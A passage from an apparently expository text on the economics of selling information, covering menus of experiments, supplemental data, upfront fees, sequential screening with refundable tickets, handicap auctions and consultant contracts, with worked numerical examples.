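Neither lender keeps a rent, but the seller does not extract the full surplus, because the pessimist still turns away one good borrower in five. This wastes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of surplus per pessimist, which the seller could avoid by supplying full information at no cost.

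### How many optimists the menu needs

The menu earns 0.10 more from each optimist and 0.04 less from each pessimist than selling full information to everyone at 0.20. If a share γ of lenders are optimists, the menu is more profitable when 0.10γ exceeds 0.04(1 − γ), that is, when γ exceeds 2/7. With equal numbers of each type, the menu earns 0.23 per lender, against 0.20 from one price for everyone and 0.15 from selling only to optimists.

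The seller has no reason to choose anything between these two policies. Let π be the share of good borrowers that the partial experiment recognises. The pessimist pays 0.2π for it. The optimist values it at 0.7π − 0.4 and would gain 0.5π − 0.4 by buying it, so the seller can charge the optimist only 0.7 − 0.5π for full information. Average revenue is

0.7γ + π(0.2 − 0.7γ)

This is linear in π. When γ is below 2/7, the seller raises π to 1. When γ is above 2/7, she lowers it to 4/5, where the optimist's rent reaches zero. Lowering π further would reduce revenue from pessimists without raising revenue from optimists.

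The menu wastes less surplus when the two lenders' values for full information are closer together. The next table holds the pessimist's belief at 0.2 and varies the optimist's.

| Optimist's belief | Price of full information | Share of good borrowers the partial experiment recognises | Surplus lost per pessimist | Menu pays if the share of optimists exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | none | 0.20 | 2/5 |
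| 0.6 | 0.40 | 1/2 | 0.10 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 4/5 | 0.04 | 2/7 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | all | 0 | (one price is enough) |

In the last row both lenders value full information at 0.2, so a single price extracts all of that value. Full extraction in this model requires equal values like these, because only full information lets a lender who is at all unsure of the state avoid every mistake. An efficient seller therefore has one product, which she can sell at only one price. Cai and Velegkas (2020) note in *How to Sell Information Optimally* that full extraction is generally impossible in this model. They contrast it with a 2012 model in which the seller can tie the price to the true state, which makes full extraction possible when buyers' beliefs are correlated with the state.

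With more than two states, the seller may be able to separate buyers who would make the same choice without more information. Suppose a farmer has to plant wheat, maize or barley, only one of which will sell, and gains 1 from the right choice. One farmer gives the three crops probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. Both would plant wheat. Full information is worth 0.5 to the first farmer and 0.4 to the second. A report that reveals only whether maize will sell is worth 0.1 to the first farmer and 0.35 to the second. The seller can charge 0.5 for full information and 0.35 for the maize report, and neither farmer keeps a rent.

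### Buyers who own different data

In the lending example, the seller cannot tailor an experiment to the errors in the lender's private evidence, because Bergemann and colleagues assume that this evidence and the seller's signal are independent given the true state. The March 2026 version of *Selling supplemental information* drops this assumption, so its seller can offer each buyer a supplement designed to fit the data they already own.

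A monopolist sells concert tickets to students, who will pay up to $50, and professionals, who will pay up to $100. Students make up 30 percent of the market. Without any data, the monopolist charges everyone $100 and earns $70 per customer. If she could recognise every student, she would charge students $50 and earn $85 per customer. She may already own a dataset that records who lives in a house and who lives in an apartment. Most people in houses are professionals, and 60 percent of people in apartments are students, so she would charge $100 to people in houses and $50 to people in apartments. She would then earn $73.40 per customer.

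A data broker thinks a monopolist is equally likely to have data on its customers' housing or not. Full information is worth $15 to a monopolist without the housing data and $11.60 to one with it, so a single price of $11.60 would leave the monopolist without the data a rent of $3.40. But suppose the only married customers are students who live in houses and professionals who live in apartments. Someone who knows customers' housing and marital status can then identify every student. The broker can sell full information for $15 to the monopolist without housing data and marital status for $11.60 to the one with it, so neither keeps a rent.

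Marital status on its own is worth nothing to a monopolist without the housing data, because both groups contain enough professionals that she would still charge everyone $100. A monopolist who owns the housing data will not pay $15 for full information, which is worth $11.60 to her, so she buys only marital status, which completes her data. Both monopolists pay exactly what the information is worth to them and can then price every ticket correctly. The broker earns an average of $13.30, which is full extraction.

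### Why a correction is worth most to the buyer it fits

The same method works whenever the buyer has only two actions, regardless of what data buyers own or how common each kind is. The seller offers each type a signal with two messages, "keep your choice" and "switch", and sends "switch" exactly when the buyer's own data would lead them to the wrong action. *Selling supplemental information* calls this a minimal complementary signal.

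Suppose that half of all borrowers default, and that a right lending decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Some lenders own a rating that flags half of the defaulters and no one else, so they are right 75 percent of the time. The seller can offer them a "switch" signal for each defaulter that the rating missed, which is worth 0.25 to them. Lenders with no rating are right half of the time and value full information at 0.5. They could use the "switch" signal to avoid the same defaulters, but they would also gain only 0.25. The seller can therefore charge 0.25 for the signal and 0.5 for full information without leaving any lender a rent.

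In general, a buyer who buys a correction meant for someone else can follow it or do the opposite. If they follow it, they switch in the same cases as the intended buyer. Every switch fixes a mistake for the intended buyer, but some of the other buyer's switches overturn right decisions. Fixing a given mistake is worth the same to both, so the other buyer gains no more than the intended buyer. Doing the opposite has the same effect as reversing their unaided choice and then following the messages. The reversal cannot help, because the unaided choice was already the best available.

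With more actions, the method still works if every wrong action is equally bad. The seller reveals the state whenever the buyer's own data would lead to a mistake, and otherwise sends one common message confirming the choice. In the paper's medical example, three illnesses are equally likely and the right treatment is worth 10. A laboratory can charge 10/3 for such a signal to a physician who can run a test for one of the illnesses, and 20/3 to a physician without the test, which is the most each would pay.

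The method can fail when some mistakes are worse than others. *Selling supplemental information* gives the general form of a counterexample, which the following example fits. An investor can choose a safe project that pays 1 in any market, a standard project that pays 2 unless the market is weak, or an ambitious project that pays 4 only in a strong market. The market is weak with probability 1/2, normal with probability 1/4 and strong with probability 1/4. Each project pays 1 on average, and choosing the best project for each market pays 2 on average.

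One investor has no data. Another owns data that reveals whether the market is strong, and so earns 1.75 and would pay up to 0.25 to learn whether other markets are weak or normal. In a strong market, the seller can send the second investor either message, since that investor will ignore it. The mix that helps the first investor least is "weak" two thirds of the time and "normal" one third of the time. Even then, the first investor would earn 4/3 by following the second investor's report, a gain of 1/3. If both investors are always to choose the right project, the first must therefore keep at least 1/12, the difference between that gain and the 0.25 the second would pay.

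The leak happens when the market is strong and the message is "normal". The investor without data then chooses the standard project and earns 2, which is still the wrong choice but pays more than the safe project. The other investor gains nothing from the message, so the seller cannot charge for it.

These results depend heavily on two assumptions. First, the seller knows what each possible dataset shows in every case. Otherwise, she could not tell when it will mislead its owner. Second, the buyer signs before seeing what their own data shows, so the seller only has to leave them no worse off on average. The classifier companies in the earlier example were in the same position, but the same records corrected any company's mistakes, so a company could profit by buying records meant for another.

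### Buyers who want to predict different things

Buyers may also agree about the state of the world but care about different parts of it. Li, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *How to Sell High-Dimensional Data Optimally*, study a seller whose data has many independent attributes, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each buyer wants to estimate a weighted sum of the attributes and loses the square of the error. The weights form the buyer's preference vector, θ, which is private. Without data, the buyer's best estimate is zero, and the average loss is the sum of the squared weights, ‖θ‖². Full information removes this loss, so it is worth ‖θ‖² to the buyer.

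The seller can offer each buyer only the weighted sum they want, at a price of ‖θ‖². Suppose buyer j buys the number meant for buyer i. It lowers j's average loss by (θᵢ·θⱼ)²/‖θᵢ‖², where θᵢ·θⱼ is the sum of the products of the two buyers' weights, and it costs ‖θᵢ‖². Buyer j gains nothing as long as

|θᵢ·θⱼ| ≤ ‖θᵢ‖²

Li and colleagues call preference vectors well separated if this holds for every i and j. They prove that the seller can extract the full surplus if and only if the vectors are well separated.

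Suppose the attributes are a person's income and health, each measured against the average. A bank puts weights of 3 on income and 0 on health, and an insurer puts weights of 1 and 2. Full information is worth 9 to the bank and 5 to the insurer. The sum of the products of their weights is 3 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 3, which is below both values, so the condition holds. The bank would gain 9/5 = 1.8 from the insurer's number, which costs 5. The insurer would gain 1 from the bank's number, which costs 9.

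If the insurer's weights are 1 and 1 instead, full information is worth only 2 to the insurer. The sum of the products is still 3, which is now too large. The bank could pay 2 for the insurer's number, which is worth 4.5 to the bank, so the seller would have to leave the bank a rent of 2.5.

The seller can avoid this by selling the insurer a slightly wrong number, income plus twice health, which is worth 1.8 to both the insurer and the bank. If she charges 1.8 for it, the bank gains nothing by buying it and pays 9 for its own number. With equal numbers of banks and insurers, she earns 5.40 on average, against 4.25 if she gave the insurer the right number and 4.50 if she sold only to banks. As with the two lenders, no buyer keeps a rent, but here the seller loses 0.2 of surplus on the insurer.

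This distortion involves no random noise. Li and colleagues prove that the seller never needs noise when there are at least as many attributes as types of buyer, because she can always report a different weighted sum. They suggest this is one reason real data products contain little deliberate randomness. They acknowledge that the normal distribution is a strong assumption, though it may be a fair approximation when the attributes are averages over many observations.

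### Buyers whose questions have related answers

A consultant's clients want answers to different questions, but the answer to one may be a good guide to another. Hoxha (2024), in *Selling Correlated Information Products*, studies how this limits what the consultant can charge. In the model, all clients are equally unsure about their own project, but they differ in which project they have and how much is at stake.

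Suppose a right decision is worth $10,000 to a large client and $4,000 to a small one, and each thinks their project is as likely to succeed as to fail. A report that tells each client whether their own project will succeed is worth $5,000 to the large client and $2,000 to the small one. If the two projects turn out the same way 65 percent of the time, the large client could use the small client's report to be right 65 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. That is worth $1,500 to the large client, less than the report's price of $2,000, so the consultant can charge each client the full value of their own report.

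If the projects turn out the same way 80 percent of the time, the small client's report is worth $3,000 to the large client. The consultant must either leave the large client a rent of $1,000 or drop the small client. Keeping both pays if at least a third of clients are small. In this example, the consultant can't charge both clients full value once the projects turn out the same way more than 70 percent of the time.

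Hoxha then lets projects vary continuously in size, θ. A right decision is worth u(θ), which rises with size. Projects of similar size usually turn out the same way, and the link weakens as the difference in size grows. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which a bad outcome changes to a good one as one moves to projects of a slightly different size. Full extraction is possible if and only if, for every size,

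u′(θ) ≤ 2λ u(θ)

where u′(θ) is the rate at which the stakes rise with size. To see why, let μ be the chance that each client's project is good, and consider a client who buys the report for a project smaller by a small amount δ. The client saves (1 − μ)u′(θ)δ on the price. The report now misleads them with a probability of about 2(1 − μ)λδ, and each mistake costs u(θ). The condition states that the saving never exceeds the cost.

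When the condition fails only for small projects, clients in the middle of the range keep the rents. Hoxha's diagrams use u(θ) = 1 − e^(−θ), a two-thirds chance that a project is good and a λ of 1. The stakes rise steeply at first and then level off, and the condition holds only for sizes above about 0.41. If the consultant gave every client full information about their own project, clients with sizes up to about 0.87 would keep a rent. The largest rent, 0.063, would go to the client of size 0.41, for whom full information is worth 0.111. Larger clients would keep less or nothing, because they would have more to lose from a report that did not quite fit their project.

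The consultant can reduce these rents by giving the smallest clients a worse report, which sometimes advises against a good project but never recommends a bad one. They pay exactly what this report is worth to them, and clients just above them in size have less to gain by posing as smaller. Under the best menu, the smallest and largest clients therefore keep no rent, and those in between keep a rent that is still highest at 0.41.

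Hoxha uses the model to explain how experts charge. If all questions have the same answer, clients differ only in their stakes, and one posted price is best, such as a tutor's hourly rate for an introductory course. If the answers are nearly unrelated, the expert can charge each client in proportion to what the advice is worth. The model assumes that each client buys only one report. Hoxha conjectures, but does not prove, that clients would gain nothing by combining several.

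### What buyers know when they buy

The models reach different conclusions largely because buyers have different private types.

| Model | What the buyer privately knows at purchase | What an efficient seller would supply | When the seller can extract everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues (two states, two actions) | How likely each state is | Full information to everyone who is unsure | All buyers value full information equally |
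| *Selling supplemental information* | Which data they own, but not yet what it shows | A correction that fits the buyer's data | Always with two actions, or if all mistakes are equally bad |
| Li and colleagues (normally distributed data) | Which quantity they want to predict | That quantity | Preference vectors are well separated |
| Hoxha | Their question and their stakes | The answer to that question | Stakes rise slowly compared with how fast answers diverge |

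In the first model, every unsure buyer needs the same product, so the seller can separate them only by selling some of them a worse version. In the other three, buyers need different products, so the seller can supply each of them efficiently and charge full value, unless one buyer's product is too useful to another.

### How much a seller can lose by offering only full information

Tailoring takes effort, so a seller may prefer to sell all her information at one price. With the pessimist and the optimist, the loss from doing so is greatest when two thirds of lenders are optimists. Full information then earns 0.20 at either price and the menu earns 0.253, so the seller gives up about a fifth of what the menu would earn.

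A seller who offers only full information at a single price can lose close to half the revenue a menu would earn, and half is the limit with two states and two actions. Suppose that 90 percent of lenders think the borrower will repay with probability 0.01 and the rest put it at 0.9. Full information is worth 0.01 to the first group and 0.1 to the second, so charging either 0.01 or 0.1 earns an average of 0.01 per lender. A menu can charge the second group 0.1 for full information and the first group about 0.009 for an experiment that identifies 90 percent of good borrowers, which earns an average of about 0.018.

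The loss can grow further when buyers care about unrelated attributes. Suppose there are three types of buyer, each interested in a different attribute. Ninety percent value theirs at 1, nine percent at 10 and one percent at 100. Full information earns an average of 1 per buyer whether it is priced at 1, 10 or 100, but selling each attribute separately earns 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.8 and leaves no rent. Li and colleagues show that with n types of buyer, a single price for full information always earns at least 1/n of what the seller would earn if it could see types, and that this share can be arbitrarily close to 1/n even when a menu could earn the full amount.

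In their 2022 article, Bergemann and colleagues use a similar construction to prove the large losses already mentioned for two states and many actions. They spread buyers' values for full information so widely that selling it earns the same at every price. Without information, buyers with different beliefs would take different actions. For almost every action, the seller offers an experiment at a price that buyers who would take that action are just willing to pay. The seller earns at least a ninth of what full information is worth to all buyers together, and that total grows in proportion to the number of actions.

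The proof guarantees a large gap only when there are many actions. With m actions, it shows that the revenue from the experiments is at least about 0.08(m − 2) times the revenue from full information, but its last step loses a further fraction of that. This guarantees no gap for ten actions, and a factor of at most about 7.5 for a hundred. The actual gap may be larger. With three states and three actions, the proven gap grows only as fast as the seventh root of the number of types.

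These are worst cases, built from very uneven distributions of buyers. In Zhong's example with evenly spread beliefs, the loss was under one percent.

A seller can usually compute the best menu even when no formula for it exists. Cai and Velegkas find it with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem, whose size grows moderately with the numbers of types, actions and states. The number of states becomes unmanageable when the data has many attributes, so Li and colleagues solve the program on a random sample of states instead. They tested this on speed records from Los Angeles highways, with buyers who wanted the fastest route between two points on a network of 47 road segments. A sample of 40 states was enough to earn about 95 percent of the revenue from the best menu.

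## Can an upfront fee take the rent away?

A buyer pays an upfront fee at signing, before learning everything that will determine their value. The fee can take the whole rent if buyers have no private information when they sign. If they already know part of their value, the seller has to leave them a rent only for that part.

### Buyers who sign before they know anything private

The lenders in the earlier example had already formed a belief about the borrower when they met the seller. With beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller charged 1/4 for full information and earned 1/8 per lender. Suppose she instead offers a subscription before any borrower has applied. Lenders do not yet know what they will believe, only that every belief between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Full information will be worth 1/4 to them on average, so each will pay up to 1/4 for a subscription that includes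 the report at no further charge. At that price, the seller earns 1/4 per lender, the entire surplus.

Some lenders will regret signing, such as one who turns out to have a belief of 0.9 and has paid 0.25 for information worth 0.1. The participation constraint has to hold only on average, at the time of signing, so the scheme depends on buyers being able to afford the fee in advance and unable to return the subscription later.

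A product that costs something to supply needs a price as well as a fee. Suppose buyers' values will be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each unit costs the seller 0.2. If she sets the later price at 0.2, buyers take the product exactly when it is worth more to them than it costs to supply. They expect to gain 0.32, so the seller can charge 0.32 at signing. Economists call a fee combined with a price per unit a two-part tariff. A higher price would reduce the seller's total earnings. At a price of 0.6, the best price without a fee, buyers would pay only 0.08 at signing, and the seller would earn 0.24 including the fee, compared with 0.16 without one.

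The seller could also sell the product outright in advance for 0.5. This earns 0.3, slightly less than the two-part tariff, because a fifth of the units go to buyers who value them below cost. If each unit cost more than about 0.41, selling in advance would earn less than posting a price once buyers know their values.

Kovalenko and Lukyanov (2026), in *Who Enters the Record?*, compare fees for an archive of earlier users' recommendations, charged either before or after users do some private research. Users whose research leaves them confident have little use for the archive. A fee charged after the research always earns less than the average value of access. The shortfall is the gain kept by users who pay plus the value lost on users who stay away. In the lending example, each is 1/16. Applying the comparison to the figures in their worked example gives about 0.128 per user for access sold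 in advance and 0.062 for the best later fee. Selling in advance also changes the archive. It records only its customers' decisions, and confident users would then be among the customers.

An entry fee can also take away the rent in an auction. Suppose two bidders will learn their values, spread evenly between 0 and 1, only when the seller lets them inspect the object. If the winner pays the loser's bid, the seller collects 1/3 on average and each bidder gains 1/6. Charging each bidder 1/6 for admission raises the seller's revenue to 2/3, the average of the higher of the two values. Eső and Szentes (2007), in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Auctions and the Handicap Auction*, begin with a similar example and point out that the fee no longer takes all the rent if bidders have private information before they pay it.

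### One access fee or a fee for each report

Zhang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Pricing Information in Search with Nonobligatory Inspection*, study a platform that sells reports on suppliers to a shopper, or to an AI agent acting for one. Each report shows one supplier's value to the shopper. Neither the platform nor the shopper knows these values at first, and the shopper can choose a supplier without buying a report on it. The platform can set the price of the first report equal to the shopper's whole expected gain from all of them and give away the rest. The shopper then reads every report and picks the best supplier, but is only as well off on average as if they had chosen without any reports.

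Fixed fees for each report can earn much less. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, suppliers' values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so most are below 1 and a few are much higher. They prove that when suppliers look alike beforehand, no set of fixed fees earns more than the best common fee, which is about 0.37 in this example.

| Number of suppliers | Access fee earns | Best fixed fee per report earns |
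|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 4.19 | 1.00 |

At a fee of 0.37, the shopper stops buying reports once one reveals a supplier worth more than 1. This takes fewer than three reports on average, however many suppliers there are. The shopper gains nothing at this fee, so the whole difference between the two columns is surplus lost because the search ends early. The access fee avoids this loss because later reports cost the shopper nothing, as they cost the platform nothing to supply.

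How much less fixed fees earn than the access fee depends on the suppliers. Zhang and colleagues prove that with n suppliers, a common fixed fee earns at least 1/(1 + ln n) of what the access fee earns, which is 30 percent for ten suppliers. In an example with three suppliers, one worth 2 or 10, one worth 1 or 9, and one worth 0 or 8, fixed fees earn 2.25 and the access fee earns 2.50. The access fee is also easier to calculate. When suppliers differ, finding the best set of fixed fees is NP-hard even if each report can reveal only one of two values, which means no known method does it quickly for every large case.

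### Buyers who already know part of their value

Suppose a company can lease a warehouse for the coming season, at no cost to the owner. The lease is worth v + s to the company. The company already knows v, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across companies. It will learn s later, when a customer decides whether to place a large order. With equal probability, the order arrives and s is +1/2, or it doesn't and s is −1/2. The value v + s can be negative because a tenant has to staff and insure the building.

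If the owner offers the lease only before s is known, each company expects it to be worth v. Her best price is 1/2, half of the companies sign, and she earns 8/32 per company. If she waits until companies know s, their values are spread evenly between −1/2 and 3/2. Her best price is then 3/4, three eighths of companies sign, and she earns 9/32 per company.

The owner can do better by letting each company choose between leasing now for 1/2 and waiting to decide at a price of 3/4. A company that leases now gains v − 1/2 on average. A company that waits will lease only if the order arrives, so it gains (v − 1/4)/2 on average. So companies with v above 3/4 lease now, those between 1/4 and 3/4 wait, and those below 1/4 never lease. The owner earns 4/32 from companies that lease now and 6/32 from those that wait, or 10/32 in total.

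| What the owner offers | Owner earns | Companies keep | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease before s is known, at 1/2 | 8/32 | 4/32 | 6/32 |
| Lease after s is known, at 3/4 | 9/32 | 4.5/32 | 4.5/32 |
| For a fee of 3/8 now, the right to a free lease later | 9/32 | 6.5/32 | 2.5/32 |
| Lease now at 1/2, or wait and pay 3/4 | 10/32 | 5/32 | 3/32 |
| For a fee of 9/16, the same right, signed before the company knows v or s | 18/32 | 0 | 0 |

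The last row shows how much the owner loses because of the company's early knowledge. A company that knows neither v nor s expects to gain 9/16 from the option to lease for free whenever the lease turns out to be worth having, and the owner can charge the full 9/16 upfront.

### Why the later information earns no rent

The rent in the menu row comes entirely from v. A company of type v + δ can pick the item meant for type v and then make the same later decisions type v would, earning δ more than type v whenever it ends up with the lease. So the envelope formula applies again, with the amount sold replaced by the chance of ending up with the lease, averaged over s.

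Under the menu, this chance is 0 for types below 1/4, 1/2 for types between 1/4 and 3/4, and 1 for types above 3/4.

If the owner could see s but not v, she would charge 3/4 when s is +1/2 and lease to every company with v above 1/4. When s is −1/2, she would charge 1/4 and lease to every company with v above 3/4. She would earn 10/32 on average, the same as with the menu. Seeing s can't reduce what she can earn, because she can always ignore it, so no contract can earn more than 10/32 as long as every company learns s.

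Companies therefore earn no rent from s, even though only they see it. They all have the same expectations about s when they sign, so the owner can charge them upfront for the average benefit of learning it. They earn a rent only from their differences in v, which they knew at signing.

### Refundable and nonrefundable tickets

Courty and Li (1998) gave the standard account of such contracts in *Sequential Screening*, using airline tickets as their main example. Half of the potential buyers are leisure travellers, who value a ticket at $600 for sure. The other half are business travellers, who value it at $1,000 if their trip goes ahead and at nothing if it does not, and the two outcomes are equally likely. An extra passenger costs the airline very little.

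If the airline waits until travellers know their plans, its best price is $600. All the leisure travellers and half of the business travellers buy, so it earns about $450 per potential buyer. If it sells in advance, it can offer a nonrefundable ticket for $600 and a fully refundable one for $1,000. Leisure travellers buy the nonrefundable ticket. Business travellers prefer the refundable one, since a nonrefundable ticket is worth only $500 to them on average. Half of the business travellers later return their tickets, and the airline earns about $550 per potential buyer. Courty and Li put the profit at almost $800 per traveller with advance sales and almost $600 without them, but those figures count every business traveller as flying.

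Every traveller knew their own type when they bought, but nobody keeps a rent here because a business traveller would gain nothing by buying the nonrefundable leisure ticket at its price. If business trips went ahead seven times in ten, that ticket would be worth $700 to a business traveller. If the airline still sold it for $600, it would have to leave each business traveller a rent of $100 by cutting the refundable fare to about $857.

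In Courty and Li's general model, a ticket has an advance price and a refund. A traveller flies if the trip turns out to be worth more than the refund, so the ticket gives them the larger of the two amounts. This is worth more to travellers whose values tend to be higher. It is also worth more to those whose values are more uncertain, because the refund protects them when the value is low. Business travellers therefore gain at least as much as leisure travellers from any ticket. The leisure traveller's participation constraint and the business traveller's incentive constraint bind, as in the two-type quality menu.

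The refund on the business ticket equals what a seat costs the airline, so business travellers fly exactly when the trip is worth more than the seat. The airline distorts the leisure ticket, and the direction depends on how the two groups differ:

- If business travellers simply tend to have higher values, the leisure refund is above the cost of a seat. Some leisure travellers give up trips that are worth more than their seats cost.
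- If business travellers have the same average value but are less certain of it, the airline may do better with a refund below the cost of a seat. Some leisure travellers then fly although the trip is worth less than the seat costs.

A low refund on the leisure ticket helps keep business travellers from buying it, because they are less certain to fly and so a low refund hurts them more. Courty and Li find that low refunds tend to be best when seats are cheap to fill, as on a plane with empty seats, and high refunds when seats are costly. The distortion is small if travellers' early knowledge is a poor predictor of what the trip will be worth.

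A single nonrefundable price is sometimes best for the seller. Suppose each buyer initially knows only v, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and later learns their value for the good, which is spread evenly between 0 and v. If the good costs nothing to supply, a seller who charges a nonrefundable price of 1/4 at the start sells to buyers with v above 1/2 and earns an average of 1/8 per buyer. No menu of refunds earns more. A seller who waits until buyers know their values earns at most about 0.10.

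Yang's general condition for this is that buyers with higher types expect higher values and are at least as uncertain, relative to those values, as lower types are. If an offer leads buyers to give up the good when its value turns out to be below 0.25, a buyer with v = 0.5 keeps 75 percent of the value and a buyer with v = 1 keeps 94 percent. The offer therefore wastes surplus and raises the rent on each dollar that remains.

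Sellers can also vary the date by which a buyer may return the product. Akan, Ata and Dana (2015), in *Revenue management by sequential screening*, study menus of return deadlines for buyers who learn their values at different times. If leisure travellers settle their plans a month before the flight and business travellers only on the day, a ticket returnable until a month before lets leisure travellers cancel trips they no longer want. Business travellers don't know their plans by then, so the return option doesn't help them and need not increase their rent.

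In *An Empirical Analysis of Sequential Screening*, Ghili tested advance pricing in an experiment on the extras that a low-cost airline in India sells with its flights. He used the results to estimate how customers' willingness to pay, and their uncertainty about it, change over time. In his simulations, the airline does best by committing to a 10 percent discount on seat selection for customers who buy early.

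### Options sold before an auction

Airlines have to wait for travellers to learn their plans, but some sellers control what buyers find out. The seller of an oil field decides which tests bidders can run there, although she may not see the results or know what they mean to each bidder. Eső and Szentes study how such a seller should release information as part of the sale.

With one buyer, the solution is a menu of options, each pairing an upfront fee with a later price. Options with higher fees have lower prices. After the buyer picks one, the seller lets the buyer learn the good's final value, and the buyer decides whether to buy at the later price. In Eső and Szentes's numerical example, the buyer's first estimate v is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The final value is v + s, where s follows a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero.

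| Buyer's estimate v | Upfront fee | Later price | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.50 |

The later price is 1 − v, which is also the amount subtracted from v to get the virtual value. Buyers with high estimates pay more upfront because they expect to use the option more often.

With several bidders, Eső and Szentes call the sale a handicap auction. Each bidder first pays for a premium from a menu, where smaller premiums cost more. The seller then releases her information, and the bidders compete. The winner pays the second-highest bid, or zero if that bid is negative, plus the premium they chose. Suppose one bidder has an estimate of 0.8 and a premium of 0.2, and another has an estimate of 0.5 and a premium of 0.5. If their final values are 1.0 and 1.2, they subtract their premiums and bid 0.8 and 0.7, so the object goes to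 the bidder who values it less. This inefficiency arises because the seller favours bidders with high estimates to get them to reveal those estimates by paying for a low premium. Fees fall as the number of bidders grows, since each bidder expects to win less often.

Eső and Szentes prove that a seller who cannot see s earns as much from this scheme as one who can. The argument for one buyer has four steps:

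1. Imagine a seller who commits to her terms and then sees s. She can always ignore it, so she earns at least as much as the real seller.
2. By the usual reasoning about virtual values, the imaginary seller supplies the good whenever v + s exceeds (1 − F(v))/f(v), which in this example is 1 − v.
3. The real seller sets the later price at that amount. A buyer who has learned v + s then takes the good in exactly the same cases.
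4. By the envelope formula, both sellers then leave the same rents, so they earn the same profit.

The real seller also has to check that no buyer can gain by misreporting v and then using the option whenever it suits them. The imaginary seller does not have this problem, because that seller sees s and makes the decisions meant for the reported type. Eső and Szentes show that no buyer gains this way if the later price falls as the estimate rises. The even distribution meets this condition, as do many other common ones.

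Some earlier models lead to the opposite advice because in them the seller must release information before buyers commit to anything. Releasing more then helps the good reach the buyer who values it most, but it also increases buyers' rents by giving them new private knowledge, so the seller holds some back. If she can charge before the release, she no longer faces this trade-off.

### What counts as new information

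The argument requires every buyer to have the same expectations, at signing, about what they will learn. This seems to rule out most real cases. For example, a geologist who has seen promising rock expects better test results than one who has not. Eső and Szentes address this by separating out the part of the later information that is new to the buyer. They measure it as the true value's percentile in the distribution of values the buyer expects, given the first estimate. Every buyer thinks the true value is as likely to fall in the lowest tenth of that distribution as in the highest, so the percentile does not depend on what the buyer already knew.

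In one of their examples, the true value V lies between 0 and 1, and the chance that it is below x is x². The buyer first sees a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and V. A buyer who sees 0.2 then thinks V is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 1. The solution is a single two-part tariff for everyone, with an upfront fee of 2/9 and a later price of 1/3. It earns the seller about 0.52 out of an average value of 0.67, while the best price without a fee earns 0.38.

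The new part can always be separated out, but the seller does as well as the imaginary seller only under further conditions. Eső and Szentes assume, for example, that the new information does not move the value more for buyers with high first estimates than for those with low ones. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the example above violates one of them and the seller still does as well as the imaginary seller.

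Li and Shi's *Discriminatory Information Disclosure* (2013) shows that the match also fails when there are gaps between types. Suppose that s is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and that the seller offers buyers with an estimate of 0.5 the option to buy later at 0.5, which they use half of the time. A buyer with an estimate of 0.7 would use the same option 70 percent of the time. The imaginary seller would make this buyer follow the 0.5 type's decisions, leaving a rent of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The real seller has to leave 0.12. This difference disappears when types form a continuous range.

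Li and Shi also find that a seller can often earn more by limiting what some buyers learn. Suppose a house seller faces a rich type and a budget type of buyer. She should let the rich type inspect the house fully, but she may do better to limit what the budget type learns. If budget buyers learn only whether the house is worth more to them than to the seller, they still buy exactly when it is. A rich buyer who poses as the budget type then learns less than a full inspection would reveal, and so has less to gain from posing.

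The warehouse is an extreme example if the owner controls what companies learn about s. For each v below 1/2, she can offer a test that reveals only whether the lease is worth exactly v + 1/2, followed by a lease at that price. A company of type v learns whether its order will arrive, leases if it will, and pays the full value. A company of any other type always gets the answer "no" and learns nothing useful. Companies with v above 1/2 lease now at 1/2, as before. The owner earns 14/32 instead of 10/32, companies keep 4/32, and every worthwhile lease takes place.

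This doesn't contradict Eső and Szentes's result, because different types learn different things about s from the test. Eső and Szentes show that the seller loses nothing by not seeing information she releases in full. The imaginary seller's profit is an upper limit only if any partial release is equally informative to every type.

### Paying a consultant according to what the client does

In *The Price of Advice*, Esö and Szentes apply the same method to a consultant whose client is deciding whether to start a project. The project costs r and brings in v + s. The client knows v, and the consultant can reveal s, possibly without understanding what it means for the client. For instance, a headhunter may know a candidate's skills but not the secret product the client wants the candidate to work on. The consultant can see whether the client goes ahead, and the contract can make the payment depend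 on that.

Suppose v is spread evenly between 0 and 1, s is spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2, the project costs 1/2, and advice costs the consultant nothing. Advice is worth most to the client with v = 1/2, who would pay up to 1/8 for it. A consultant who charges one flat fee earns the most by setting it at 1/18. A third of clients will pay that, so the consultant earns about 0.0185 per client, averaged over all clients.

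Under Esö and Szentes's contract, the client pays an upfront fee, plus (b − F(v))/f(v) if they go ahead. The number b plays the same role as γ did when buyers had different alternatives, because an optimistic client can go ahead without advice. In this example b is 1/2, so the second payment is 1/2 − v, which is negative for optimistic clients.

| | Client with v = 0.4 | Client with v = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
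| Decision without advice | refuse | go ahead |
| Upfront fee | 0.0225 | 0.1225 |
| Further payment on going ahead | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Total if the advice changes nothing | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Total if the advice changes the decision | 0.1225 | 0.1225 |

Each client therefore pays 0.10 more if the advice changes their mind. The consultant earns about 0.0208 per client, an eighth more than with a flat fee. The client with v = 1/2 keeps the largest rent, 1/16, half of what the advice is worth to them. If every client would refuse the project without advice, those who go ahead pay more. Esö and Szentes suggest that advisers' success fees on completed mergers may work this way. If every client would go ahead without advice, those who drop the project pay more.

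The consultant earns as much as if she could see s, for the same reason as the seller of options. The main model assumes that s is independent of v and that the client has no other private information, such as how reliable their own estimate is. A client who privately knew that their estimate was poor would value the advice more and could also keep a rent for that knowledge. When advice is costly to give, the consultant turns away clients who are already nearly certain.

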